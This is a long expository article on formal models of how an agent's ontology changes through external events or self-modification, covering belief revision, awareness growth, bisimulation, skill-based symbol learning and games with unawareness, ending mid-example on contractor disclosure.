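# How an Agent's Ontology Changes: Formal Models of External Events and Self-Modification

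## What an agent's ontology is and how it can change

An agent's ontology is the set of things, states and distinctions it uses to model the world. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the word more narrowly, for the possibilities that a particular model can express. De Blanc (2011) used it in this sense in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* to describe the "ontological crisis" of an agent whose goal has no clear meaning in its new model.

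An ontology that once worked well for an agent can become inadequate. The agent may modify itself, for example by adding a new sense, or another agent may introduce something into the world that the ontology can't represent.

### Agents, states and beliefs

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it has observed. Suppose a person wants a cup of coffee and has an open carton of milk in the fridge. Her actions are to pour the milk in, drink the coffee black, or sniff the carton first. If she sniffs it, her observation is either an off smell or no off smell. A state is a description of the world at one moment, and the state space is the set of all states. Her model has two states, one in which the milk is fresh and one in which it is sour. She doesn't know which state holds, so she has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states. It assigns each state a nonnegative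 number, and these numbers add up to one. A utility function assigns a number to each state or history according to how much she values it. For example, she might assign 10 to coffee with fresh milk, −10 to coffee with sour milk and 4 to black coffee.

Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, give the usual rule for keeping a belief current. Let b be the old belief, a the action, and o the observation that follows it. The new belief in a state s′ is then

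b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′, a) × Σₛ b(s) p(s′ | s, a)

where ∝ means that one rescales the results until they add up to one. The sum is a prediction: for every state s that the world might have been in, it multiplies the probability of s by the chance that the action leads from s to s′. The factor in front is a correction, and it favours the states in which the observation was likely.

Last night the person was certain that the milk was fresh. If fresh milk turns sour overnight one time in ten, she predicts that in the morning it will be fresh with probability 0.9 and sour with probability 0.1, so pouring it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. In the morning she sniffs the carton and notices an off smell. She would notice one nine times in ten if the milk were sour, and one time in ten if it were fresh, because there is old cheese in the fridge. The joint probability with the smell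 is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for fresh milk and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for sour milk, so she now gives each a probability of 0.5. The expected utility of pouring drops to 0, and she drinks her coffee black.

Some formal models have no explicit states. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines an agent with a finite set of actions and a finite set of percepts, or inputs. The agent's belief gives the probability of the next percept after any history of actions and percepts, and its utility function scores histories. The ontology of such an agent consists of those two sets and the histories that can be formed from them.

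### Why conditioning cannot change an ontology

Now suppose that the flatmate finished the milk in the night and refilled the carton with oat drink. The person's held ontology, the distinctions her model draws, still contains only fresh and sour. Her needed ontology, the distinctions she would have to draw to predict the results of her actions correctly, now includes a third state, oat drink. However often she sniffs the carton, her belief will only shift between fresh and sour.

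The standard way for a Bayesian agent to learn is conditioning (or conditionalisation). After learning A, the agent sets its new probability for any B to P(A & B)/P(A). Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* uses the example of a friend called Jan, whose politics you are unsure about. You assign probability 3/12 to her being liberal, 2/12 to centrist and 7/12 to conservative, and then you learn that she isn't conservative. Conditioning changes these probabilities to 3/5, 2/5 and 0, but the set of three states stays the same.

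Suppose you learn the concept "leftist", which you take to name a fourth position, but learn nothing about Jan. The probabilities of the old three positions add up to one, and they still do after you condition on anything the old model can express, so no probability is left for the fourth. Adding "leftist" to the model with probability zero doesn't help either, because conditioning divides that zero by a positive number, which still gives zero.

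Conditioning fails for a different reason when a state is split. In Pettigrew's second case, you assign probability 4/5 to Jan being on the left and 1/5 to Jan being on the right, then notice that people on either side can be libertarian or authoritarian. Any non-negative probabilities for "left-libertarian" and "left-authoritarian" that add up to 4/5 agree with your old belief about the left. Conditioning can't determine which pair to use, because it computes new probabilities from old ones and the old model had no probability for "left-libertarian". Steele and Stefánsson make the general point in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that ordinary Bayesian learning constrains the probabilities over a given space of possibilities, whereas a growth in awareness revises the space. Awareness here means having a possibility in one's model, whether or not one thinks it likely.

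An agent can reserve some probability for a catch-all state, "something else". Steele and Stefánsson discuss several philosophers who have proposed versions of this. The reserve gives a newly conceived possibility somewhere to draw its probability from. But someone who holds back two per cent for "something else in the carton" has no idea how it smells or what it does to coffee, so she can neither learn about it from a sniff nor work out what pouring it is worth. And once she thinks of oat drink, she faces the splitting problem again, because she has to divide the two per cent between oat drink and whatever else there might be.

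### Expansion, refinement, coarsening and replacement

Steele and Stefánsson's main example is a filmgoer who doesn't know what the local cinema is showing. She considers two languages, French and German, and two genres, thriller and comedy, which makes four possibilities. If it then occurs to her that the film could be a drama, she has six. This is an expansion, an ontology change that adds possibilities the old model left out. If she instead realises that the film's language may be hard or easy to follow, the change is a refinement, which splits each of the original four possibilities in two and gives her eight.

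Counting the possibilities doesn't always distinguish refinement from expansion. If only French comes in hard and easy versions, only the French possibilities split, and she again has six. Steele and Stefánsson therefore look at the length of a possibility, meaning the number of basic propositions that are true in it. Refinement makes at least some possibilities longer ("French, thriller, easy" in place of "French, thriller"), while expansion adds new ones of the old length. Many real changes combine the two.

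Coarsening is the reverse of refinement. A filmgoer who finds that she enjoys thrillers and comedies equally can drop genre and keep two states, French and German. Of all the forms of ontology change, this is the one where beliefs are easiest to update, because the probability of a merged state is the sum of the probabilities of the states it combines. Afterwards, she can no longer express anything about genre.

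In a replacement, the agent discards its old states for new ones that neither add to nor subdivide them. Suppose the filmgoer used to sort films into thrillers and comedies, but now has a child to bring along and sorts them into suitable and unsuitable instead. Each new category contains some thrillers and some comedies, so to get the new probabilities from her old ones, she also needs to know what share of each genre is suitable. If she had enough memory to keep both ways of sorting, the change would be a refinement, so whether an agent replaces or refines its states can depend on how much it can store.

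Steele and Stefánsson use "replacement" more broadly. In their model, a possibility is a function that marks each basic proposition true or false. A function over five propositions differs from any function over four, so strictly speaking the spaces before and after any growth in awareness share no members. They allow that old and new possibilities can still be matched by description, for example by pairing the old "French, thriller" with the new "French, thriller". Replacement in the narrower sense covers the changes in which this matching also fails.

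### A changed world, a corrected belief and a changed agent

An agent's ontology can change because of external events, especially the actions of other agents, or because the agent modifies itself. An agent modifies itself when it changes its own sensors, actions, policy (the rule by which it picks actions), goals or representation. Neither kind of event always changes the ontology. If milk sours overnight, a person whose ontology already has states for fresh and sour milk doesn't need a new one. Similarly, an agent that replaces its utility function with another over the same states has modified itself but kept its ontology.

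When a carton of milk smells odd to someone, the world may have changed because the milk has gone off or her flatmate has tampered with it. Or nothing may have changed, and she was wrong about the milk from the start because the shop sold her goat's milk. She may also have changed herself. If she gave up smoking a month ago and her sense of smell has come back, the carton may smell odd to her even though it smells as it always did.

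*On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) distinguishes two ways of changing a body of beliefs. It uses "update" for bringing beliefs up to date when the world has changed, and "revision" for taking in new information about a world that hasn't changed. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues illustrate the difference with a basket that holds either an apple or a banana. If you learn that it contains no banana, you revise your beliefs and conclude that it contains an apple. If you learn instead that somebody has just removed any banana that was in it, you update each possibility separately. If the basket held an apple, it still does, and if it held a banana, it is now empty, so you conclude that it holds an apple or nothing.

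Both conclusions, however, come from the same four states, with each fruit either in or out. The empty basket was in the state space all along, though you had ruled it out at first. Update and revision are therefore both changes of belief, and a changed world calls for a changed ontology only if it has moved into a condition that the state space lacks. The two distinctions cross, as the carton shows:

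| | The model already has the state | The model lacks the state |
|---|---|---|
| The world has changed | The milk turned sour overnight | The flatmate refilled the carton with oat drink |
| The world was always so | The milk was sour when she bought it | The carton held goat's milk, and she knew only cow's |
| The agent has changed | She has a cold, and her model includes "nose blocked" | She can now smell a stage between fresh and sour |

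Friedman and Halpern argue in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* that the contrast between static and changing worlds is somewhat misleading. Revision requires propositions to keep the same truth value, and Bayesian updating makes a similar assumption. "The block is on the table" can become false, but "the block is on the table at time 0" can't. If every proposition has a time stamp, the agent can treat a change in the world as another fact about history to learn, and update comes very close to meeting the formal requirements for revision. Time stamps handle a changing world very well, but they don't help with a changing vocabulary, since an agent can't use the proposition "the carton holds oat drink at time 3" unless it already has the concept of oat drink.

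An agent often can't tell whether its earlier belief was wrong, the world has changed, or its own senses have changed. Sakama and Inoue, in *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates*, describe a reasoner who believes that the bird Tweety has a broken wing and then meets evidence to the contrary. The wing may have healed or may never have been broken, and the new evidence alone doesn't generally settle which. The answer affects what else the agent should believe. If the carton held goat's milk from the start, yesterday's coffee contained it too, but not if the flatmate swapped the contents overnight. If the person's sense of smell has changed, everything she smelled while she smoked is weaker evidence than she thought.

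### Agents inside the world they model

Many standard theories of rational action leave little room for these difficulties. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), explain why with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives in the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same kind of parts, has no well-defined input and output channels, and can think about and alter herself. Alexei's formal counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which assigns some probability to every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

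Alexei handles a change in the world and a mistaken belief in the same way, by crossing games off his list. That is all he has to do, because each game already contains its whole future, including any surprises. This assumes realizability, which means that the agent gives the true environment at least some probability from the outset. An agent as small as Emmy can't count on that. *Embedded Agency* notes that without realizability, a Bayesian still predicts almost as well as its best hypothesis, but its beliefs may oscillate forever and its estimates of latent variables (quantities it infers but never observes directly) may be bad.

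A small agent could in principle have the right model of its universe. It might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out only a few of the consequences. To act, it would still need high-level models of things like tables and chairs, and the distinctions in those models can turn out to be wrong.

A fixed boundary between agent and environment makes changes to the agent even harder to represent. Everitt and colleagues point out that in the standard setup, actions affect only the environment, and the environment affects the agent only through percepts. This setup cannot represent a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its own code, or a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer.

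*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) shows how special such a boundary is. In its model, the environment is a computation that can simulate any algorithm, and the agent is a finite piece of it. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an unbounded grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own and its eight neighbours' current colours. Some cells store the agent's internal state, and others serve as its inputs and outputs. Suppose that for some number of steps k, the input cells are the only outside cells that affect the internal state k steps ahead. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the familiar picture of an agent separate from a partly hidden environment then holds. If other outside cells can also affect the internal state, the result no longer guarantees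 this picture, and something besides the agent's percepts can rewrite the agent.

Any formal account of an ontology change therefore has to specify or assume what triggers the change, what form it takes, and what the agent carries over from the old ontology to the new. The trigger and the form can vary independently. The person with the carton might split "fresh" in two because her flatmate has begun to buy two kinds of milk, or because her own sense of smell has improved. Both changes are refinements, and in both cases her old probability of 0.9 for "fresh" doesn't determine how to divide it between the two new categories. Similarly, her utilities of 10 for fresh milk and −10 for sour don't determine a value for oat drink.

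## Why a changed world or a changed agent needs different states

One way to find which distinctions an agent needs is to start with an overly detailed description of the world and merge all the states that the agent can treat alike without making wrong predictions. The standard criterion for merging two states is bisimulation. It depends on how the world responds to the agent's actions and on what the agent senses, so a change in either can change the number of states the agent needs.

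### The coarsest adequate set of states

Take a model with a finite set of states and a set of actions. Each state gives the agent an observation, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Now sort the states into classes. The sorting is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class meet these conditions:

- s and t give the same observation.
- For every action a and every class C, the probability of landing somewhere in C is the same from s as from t. In symbols, Σ P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | t, a), where both sums run over the states s′ in C.

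Actions taken in s and t may lead to different states, as long as they lead to the same classes with the same probabilities. Because those classes meet the conditions too, s and t also lead to the same observations with the same probabilities at every later step.

Giving each state its own class always qualifies, but the useful sorting is the coarsest, the one with the fewest classes. Givan, Dean and Greig defined bisimulation in 2003 for Markov decision processes, models with states, actions and rewards. Castro, Panangaden and Precup restate that definition in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. It requires states in the same class to have the same rewards instead of the same observations.

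Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, had already published an algorithm that finds the coarsest sorting. With observations in place of rewards, it works as follows:

1. Put states in the same block if they give the same observation.
2. Choose a block C, a block B (which may be C itself) and an action a. For each state in C, compute the probability that a leads into B.
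3. If these probabilities differ, split C into smaller blocks, one for each value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no block splits under any action.

Dean and Givan prove that any two states that step 3 separates are in different blocks of the coarsest sorting. The algorithm therefore never undoes a split, and it reaches the same result regardless of the order in which it checks the blocks. The number of checks grows with the square of the number of final blocks. If the initial blocks separate states with different rewards, an optimal policy for the reduced model is also optimal for the original.

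In one of their examples, three yes-or-no variables A, B and C make eight states, and the reward depends only on A. The algorithm reduces these to three states: A true, A false with B true, and A and B both false. It ignores C because C never influences A or B. B matters only while A is false, so an agent may need a distinction in one part of its state space but not in another.

### A crate, a gate and a colour sensor

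A robot moves between a dock and an aisle, carrying a crate that is either red or blue. It senses only its position. "Forward" takes it from the dock to the aisle, and "back" takes it from the aisle to the dock. A modeller who knows about the colours would list four states:

| State | Forward, no gate | Forward, with gate | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, red | Aisle, red | Aisle, red | Dock, red |
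| Dock, blue | Aisle, blue | Dock, blue | Dock, blue |
| Aisle, red | Aisle, red | Aisle, red | Dock, red |
| Aisle, blue | Aisle, blue | Aisle, blue | Dock, blue |

Without the gate, the algorithm starts with one block for the dock and one for the aisle. "Forward" leads from both dock states into the aisle block with probability 1, and "back" leads from both aisle states into the dock block with probability 1. No block splits, so two states are enough.

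Then another agent installs a gate that lets the robot into the aisle only with a red crate, but lets it out with either colour. The algorithm starts with the same two blocks, but "forward" now leads into the aisle with probability 1 from "dock, red" and 0 from "dock, blue", so the dock block splits. The aisle block then splits too, because "back" leads to "dock, red" with probability 1 from "aisle, red" and 0 from "aisle, blue". The robot now needs four states because colour determines whether it can get back into the aisle, even though colour doesn't affect whether it can leave.

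Suppose instead that nobody installs a gate and the robot fits itself with a colour sensor. The transitions stay the same, but each of the four states now gives a different observation. Step 1 therefore puts each state in its own block, and these blocks can't be split further.

The external change and the self-modification thus lead to the same four states, but whether the sensor adds states depends on what the agent has to predict. If the initial blocks separate states by reward, as in Dean and Givan's version, and the robot earns one point in the aisle whatever it carries, the sensor alone adds no states. The gate still adds two, because colour affects whether the robot can reach the aisle and earn the point.

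### The needed and the held ontology come apart

After the gate appears, the robot's needed ontology has four states, but its held ontology still has two. Suppose half of all crates are red, and the robot has learned from its first attempts with many crates that "forward" fails half the time. With only one state for the dock, it must treat every attempt there alike, so it predicts three failures in a row with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. But it keeps the same crate throughout. If the crate is blue, every attempt fails, and if it is red, the first attempt succeeds, so the true probability of three failures is 0.5.

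The robot can't correct this by choosing a different failure rate. The rate would have to be about 0.79 to give three failures a probability of 0.5, and the robot would then be wrong about first attempts. A robot with four states gets both right even though it can't see colour. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that the crate is blue, raises this to 1 after one failure, and so predicts three failures with probability 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5.

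The two-state robot can detect the mismatch without a concept of colour. If it makes up to three attempts with each of 80 crates, it expects about 10 runs of three failures and gets about 40. It can also check whether past failures help to predict the next one. Under its model they shouldn't once it knows that it is at the dock, but every retry fails.

The robot sees this evidence only if it tries the same crate again. If it instead swaps its crate for a random new one after every attempt, each attempt fails with probability 0.5 regardless of earlier results, as the robot predicts. Its two states are adequate for that policy, but not for policies that retry a crate.

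With the colour sensor, the robot may notice the mismatch at the first reading, because its model does not include colour readings. If it treats them as noise that is red half the time, it makes the same error as with the gate. It assigns probability 0.125 to three red readings in a row, but the true probability is again 0.5 when all three come from the same crate.

*An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (2024) shows that, in a world without chance, if a robot adapts its internal states to minimise surprise, those states become equivalent to the environment in the sense of bisimulation. A robot that is still surprised in such a world therefore lacks a distinction it needs. But the surprise doesn't identify the distinction. If blue crates are also heavier, a gate that weighs the crates would produce the same run of failures. The robot could add a hidden variable with two values to its model,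 as some learning algorithms do, and predict correctly without finding out what the variable stands for.

### Distinctions that are too fine

Bisimilar states always give the same probabilities for future observations, but states that give the same probabilities aren't always bisimilar. Castro and colleagues construct two starting states that both lead to the rewards 0 and 1, followed by either ones forever or twos forever, with probability one half each. A random transition determines whether ones or twos follow, and it happens at the first step from one starting state and at the second step from the other. Both starting states give each sequence of rewards the same probability, yet they aren't bisimilar, because after one step the outcome is settled in one case and open in the other.

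Bisimulation on the world's states can therefore give an agent more states than it needs for prediction. Castro and colleagues prove that the discrepancy disappears if one applies a strong form of bisimulation to the agent's beliefs instead. The discrepancy doesn't arise in the crate example, because the robot can tell all four states apart by acting. At the dock it can try the gate, and from the aisle it can go back and then try the gate.

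The probabilities also have to match exactly. If a gate jammed once in a million passages for blue crates and never for others, the robot would strictly need four states. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, point out that transition probabilities often come from experiments and are only approximate, and that a tiny change in them can make the measured difference between two states jump. They define a robust bisimilarity that avoids these jumps and is stricter than ordinary bisimilarity, and they give an efficient algorithm for it. In an example from *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026), three pairs of states are bisimilar but only one pair is robustly so.

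An agent with little memory might prefer to merge states that behave almost alike. But *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) proves that finding the smallest model that matches a given one within a fixed tolerance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Checking whether two models match exactly takes only polynomial time. De Blanc instead uses bisimulation to translate an agent's goal from an old model into a new one.

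### Skills and the symbols needed for planning

An agent that only wants to plan has to know whether it can carry out its plans, but it doesn't have to predict everything it will observe. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) work out what such an agent has to represent. Their agent has a detailed low-level state space, such as joint angles and camera data, and a collection of skills. Each skill has a control program, a rule for when to stop, and an initiation set, which contains the low-level states from which the agent can run the skill. A symbol is a name for a set of low-level states, together with a test for whether the current state belongs to the set.

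A plan is a sequence of skills o₁, …, oₙ that the agent will run from somewhere in a starting set Z. It is feasible if the agent is certain to be able to run every skill when its turn comes. The image Im(X, o) is the set of all states in which the agent might find itself after running skill o from somewhere in X. The theorem is that an agent can determine whether any plan is feasible if it can represent the initiation set of each skill and compute images. To prove it, Konidaris and colleagues give the procedure:

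1. Check that Z is a subset of the initiation set of o₁.
2. Compute Z₁ = Im(Z, o₁) and check that it is a subset of the initiation set of o₂.
3. Continue in the same way to the end of the plan.

The plan is feasible if and only if every check succeeds. The theorem covers only the sufficiency of these ingredients, but Konidaris and colleagues argue that they are also necessary, because any other correct test would have to express the same conditions for each pair of successive skills. Their argument applies to an agent that must be able to judge every plan from every starting set. An agent that uses only a few plans might need fewer symbols.

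In the crate example, let the skills be "go to the aisle" and "go to the dock". Before the gate appears, the robot can run "go to the aisle" from either dock state, so symbols for "at the dock" and "in the aisle" are enough. After the gate appears, that skill's initiation set shrinks to "dock, red". Suppose the robot is in the aisle with a crate of unknown colour and plans to go to the dock and return. The image of "go to the dock" contains both dock states, so it isn't a subset of "dock, red" and the plan isn't feasible. If the robot knows that its crate is red, the image contains only "dock, red" and the plan is feasible. The robot therefore needs a symbol for colour even though its control programs haven't changed.

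A new skill can have the same effect without any gate. If the robot learns to shelve crates but can grip only red ones, the initiation set of "shelve" is "aisle, red", and the robot again needs a symbol for colour. The colour sensor alone changes no initiation set or image, so the robot can plan with its old skills and symbols. Konidaris and colleagues note that, in general, extra sensors enlarge the low-level space and make skills harder to build, but the size of this space no longer matters for planning once the agent has the skills.

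Different skills can also require an entirely different set of symbols. In another of their examples, a robot moves around a room. If its skills take it to the middle of each wall, it needs symbols such as "at the left wall". If it instead follows the walls until it reaches a corner or a door, it needs symbols such as "in the lower left corner". A robot that exchanges one set of skills for the other must therefore replace its ontology.

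In *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, Konidaris (2015) concludes that an agent must change its representation whenever it adds high-level skills. It always has to add a description of the new skill, but it needs new symbols only if its existing ones can't express the skill's initiation set and images. Sometimes it can drop symbols. For example, a robot that moves an apple between two boxes starts with five motor skills, and its states include details such as whether the gripper surrounds the apple. Once it has combined these skills into one that moves the apple to the other box, it needs only "apple in box 1" and "apple in box 2". This coarsening works because the robot no longer plans with the five separate skills.

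The construction assumes that the environment stays fixed while the agent's goals vary, and that the agent already has its skills. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) instead learns symbols from demonstrations and then uses them to learn skills. The construction also requires images that are simple enough to compute. No useful set of symbols could describe a skill that sent every state to its own arbitrary successor. Konidaris and colleagues therefore concentrate on two types of skill. The first type ends in much the same set of states wherever it begins, and each such skill needs only two symbols. The second type does this for some variables and leaves the rest unchanged. "Go to the aisle" is of the second type, because it sets the position but not the colour.

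The theorem also requires plans to succeed with certainty, which is impractical for a robot that learns its symbols from data, because a small error in the learned boundary of a set can make a workable plan look infeasible. Konidaris and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which probability distributions over states replace sets of states, and the agent computes the probability that it can complete the plan. For example, a robot at the dock with a random crate might consider the plan "aisle, dock, aisle". The first skill works with probability 0.5. If it works, the crate is red and the other two skills also work, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.5. The two-state robot would instead calculate 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25.

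They tested this version on a physical robot that moved a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard and learned its own symbols from depth images, map positions and joint angles. One symbol concerned the switch for the cupboard light. The robot needed it because the light washed out the markers it used to find the bottle, so a robot that saw differently might not have needed the symbol. The robot learned no symbol for "bottle in the cupboard". The bottle could be in only three places, and the robot already had symbols for the other two, the cooler and the gripper.

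### Where the finer description comes from

All the calculations about the crate start from a four-row table that the two-state robot doesn't have. Dean and Givan's algorithm takes a complete model as input and can split a block of states but never a single state. If the robot runs it on its own model, with one state for the dock and one for the aisle, it gets the same two states back. The skills-to-symbols construction has a similar limit. A symbol names a set of low-level states, so a robot whose low-level data contain no information about colour can't form a symbol for "dock, red". Both methods let a modeller who already has the finer description work out which parts of it the agent needs.

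*The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (Ay and Löhr, 2016) separates an external observer's view of the world from the agent's own. *Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. Ay and Löhr build the smallest set of distinctions that fits both the agent's sensors and the way the world responds to each action. They start with the distinctions the sensors make, add those needed to determine the probability of each existing distinction after every action, and repeat this step, possibly forever. This amounts to partition refinement for worlds that may have infinitely many states. They assign the resulting description to the observer and define the agent's *Umwelt* as a subset of its distinctions.

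A modeller who has the finer description can calculate the states needed before and after a change, but standard models don't relate the two results. Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* that, under general conditions, there is a unique smallest internal system with which a robot can do a given task. They assume its sensors and actuators stay fixed, so a robot with a new sensor has to be treated as a new problem. Weinstein (2025), in *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science*, makes the same criticism of the usual robotics model, in which the state space consists of all positions the robot's body can take in its environment. If a rod-shaped robot gains a joint, its possible positions and motor commands both change, and the model doesn't specify how the new state space relates to the old one. Moving the robot to a new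 environment causes a similar problem. A camera reacts to light predictably anywhere, but in this model its behaviour in the old environment doesn't determine what it will register in the new one.

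## How other agents' actions reveal new possibilities

An agent can notice that its predictions fail without knowing which distinction its model lacks. Sometimes another agent reveals that distinction by making a move the model doesn't contain. A chess player who has never heard of castling learns that it exists when her opponent castles. Game theorists say she was unaware of castling, rather than uncertain about it.

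### Players who see different games

In the extensive form, a game is a tree. Each node is a point at which somebody moves, each branch is an action, and each path through the tree ends in a payoff for every player. A player's information set contains the nodes that she can't tell apart when it is her turn. A strategy gives an action for each of her information sets. In standard game theory, players may have different information, but they all reason about the same tree.

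*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) generalizes extensive-form games to players who may be unaware of some moves. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) uses a related framework that Schipper developed with Heifetz and Meier. In this framework, a game has several trees, the largest of which contains every physically possible move, while the smaller ones leave some moves out. When a player reaches a node of the largest tree, her information set may lie in a smaller tree. She then takes the smaller tree to be the whole game and chooses accordingly. Another player who is aware of more moves can work out what she will do, because the smaller trees are part of the larger one.

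*Self-Confirming Games* (Schipper, 2017) lists the rules these information sets must obey. A player may be unaware of some actions but can't imagine ones that don't exist. She remembers what she did and what she knew. She also expects to see the same tree for the rest of the game, so she never anticipates her own discoveries.

Schipper uses rationalizability to predict how such players behave. The first step is to delete every strategy that isn't a best reply to any belief about the other players. The next is to delete every strategy that is a best reply only if the others use deleted strategies, and to repeat this until no more can be deleted. The remaining strategies are rationalizable. In the extensive-form version, a player who sees an unexpected move still looks for a rational explanation of it and gives up only if there is none.

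### A discovery that changes the next game

In Schipper's first example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an assistant. If she delegates, the assistant chooses left, middle or right, but the manager is unaware of middle. Left and right would each give her more than doing the job herself, so she delegates. Middle is best for the assistant, so he chooses it and gets 10, while she gets 0. She is now aware of middle, so if they play again, she will expect him to choose it and will do the job herself.

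Every solution concept that game theorists had proposed for games with unawareness selects the first round's play, in which the manager delegates and the other player picks middle. Schipper argues that this play can't be an equilibrium in the usual sense of a pattern that players settle into through experience. The manager delegates only because she is unaware of middle, and playing the game once makes her aware of it.

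Schipper calls the game the players play next the discovered version of the first. It has the same players, trees and payoffs, and only the information sets differ. To construct it, he finds the smallest tree that covers everything each player was aware of at any point in the round. If any of her information sets lay in a poorer tree, he moves them up to this tree. He proves that each way of playing a game leads to exactly one discovered version, in which nobody is aware of less than before. Players also keep the same information about each other's moves. For example, if the manager couldn't tell two nodes apart in the first round, she still can't in the second.

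The manager's held ontology has expanded, but the world hasn't changed, since the assistant could have chosen middle all along. Schipper's model keeps the tree of physical moves fixed. It can therefore represent a player discovering an existing gate, but it can represent someone building a new one only if the modeller includes building as a move from the start.

A stochastic game moves from state to state depending on what the players do. Schipper builds one in which each state is a complete game with unawareness, and playing that game leads with probability 1 to its discovered version. This stochastic game, together with a rule for how the players behave in every state, forms a discovery process. The manager's process has two states. In the first game she delegates, which leads to the second game. There she does the job herself, and the process stays in that game. Schipper calls the second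 game self-confirming, because the players' behaviour in it no longer changes what anyone is aware of.

### A move that rational players never reveal

A self-confirming game doesn't have to be one in which everybody sees everything. In Schipper's second example, the manager has an extra move. If the assistant chooses left, she can extend the project, which leads to the best outcome for both of them. She is aware of this move but still unaware of middle. The assistant is aware of middle but unaware that she can extend the project. They play as follows:

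1. The manager delegates, because she expects to do better than she would on her own.
2. The assistant compares his options without the extension. Middle gives him more than left, so he chooses middle.
3. The manager discovers middle. The assistant discovers nothing, because she could have extended the project only after left.
4. In the second round, the manager sees the whole tree and knows that the assistant doesn't. She expects him to choose middle again, so she does the job herself.

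From then on, every round goes like the second, and the assistant never finds out about the extension. Nothing he observes contradicts his model, even though it leaves out the move that matters most to him. The manager would gain from telling him, but the game has no move for that.

If the assistant had irrationally chosen left in the first round, he would have seen the manager extend the project. He would then choose left in every later round, both players would get their best outcome, and the manager would never learn about middle. The players' final ontologies thus depend on how they happened to play, and here a mistake leaves them better off than rational play does.

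### When discovery stops

Schipper proves that every discovery process reaches a self-confirming game. There are finitely many ways to assign information sets to a finite tree, so the process can pass through only finitely many games. If it never settled, it would have to return to a game it had already left. It can't, because each change of game increases at least one player's awareness and reduces no one's.

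He then defines a self-confirming equilibrium, which requires three things of every player:

- Her awareness stays the same from the beginning of the game to the end.
- Her actions are best replies, given her beliefs, at every point that the players actually reach.
- Nothing that she observes contradicts those beliefs.

The manager's first game has no such equilibrium, because rational play always makes her aware of middle. One exists in any finite game in which all players have the same awareness throughout, even if they are all unaware of the same moves. Schipper's main theorem is that from any finite game with unawareness, players who use only rationalizable strategies can reach a self-confirming game that has a self-confirming equilibrium in rationalizable strategies. He doesn't model how players in that game would learn to play the equilibrium.

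The theorem assumes that the same players meet in every round and care only about the current one. A player who cared about later rounds might try an unattractive action to see what happens, especially if he suspected that he was missing something. Schipper sketches how to model such a suspicion. In his example, two players always receive equal payoffs, and the first player can stop immediately for a payoff of 4. If he continues, one of his actions seems to guarantee 3, but it can also let the other player use a move that the first player is unaware of. He never tries that action because 3 is less than 4.

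Schipper then adds an imaginary move called "something" to this player's tree and gives it a payoff. If the payoff is high enough, the player continues and discovers the real move. But the modeller has to choose that payoff, because the player can't work out what "something" is worth, just as he couldn't with a catch-all state.

### Revealing an option on purpose

The manager discovers middle as a side effect of the assistant's choice, but players can also reveal moves deliberately. In another of Schipper's examples, two friends want to attend the same event, but each prefers a different one. The first friend can also stay out for a payoff of 2, but the second is unaware of this option. In the first of two rounds she stays out, which shows him that she can, and in the second she comes along. He reasons that she would give up a guaranteed 2 only if she expected more, and she can get more only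 at her favourite event, so he goes there too. He couldn't have reasoned this way if she had come along in the first round, because he wouldn't have known that she was giving anything up.

*Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2023) gives an example in which a player does better by staying silent. Rowena and Colin each choose an action at the same time. Colin is aware of two actions, B and S, and before they choose, Rowena can tell him about a third, M. If she does, he will choose M, because it is his best action whatever she does. If she doesn't, he chooses B, and she gets more by choosing M herself, so she doesn't tell him.

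Under ordinary rationalizability, a player may recklessly reveal an action that would badly hurt her if her opponent took it, because she is allowed to believe that he won't. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper therefore proposed prudent rationalizability, in which a player must give some probability to every strategy that her opponent might reasonably use, as far as she is aware of it.

### Which costs a contractor reveals

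*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) applies a version of prudent rationalizability to procurement. A buyer wants a contractor to produce some quantity of a good. His cost per unit is 0.99, 1.99 or 2.99, and only he knows which. In the standard theory, she offers a menu with one contract for each cost and lets him choose. A low-cost contractor could take a contract meant for a higher-cost one, so she has to offer him enough profit, called an information rent, to make him choose the contract meant for him.

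In Francetich and Schipper's model, the buyer is unaware of some of the costs. Before she writes the menu, the contractor can tell her that they exist. For instance, he might mention that jobs like hers sometimes need an extra step that adds 1 to the cost of each unit, without telling her what his own cost is.

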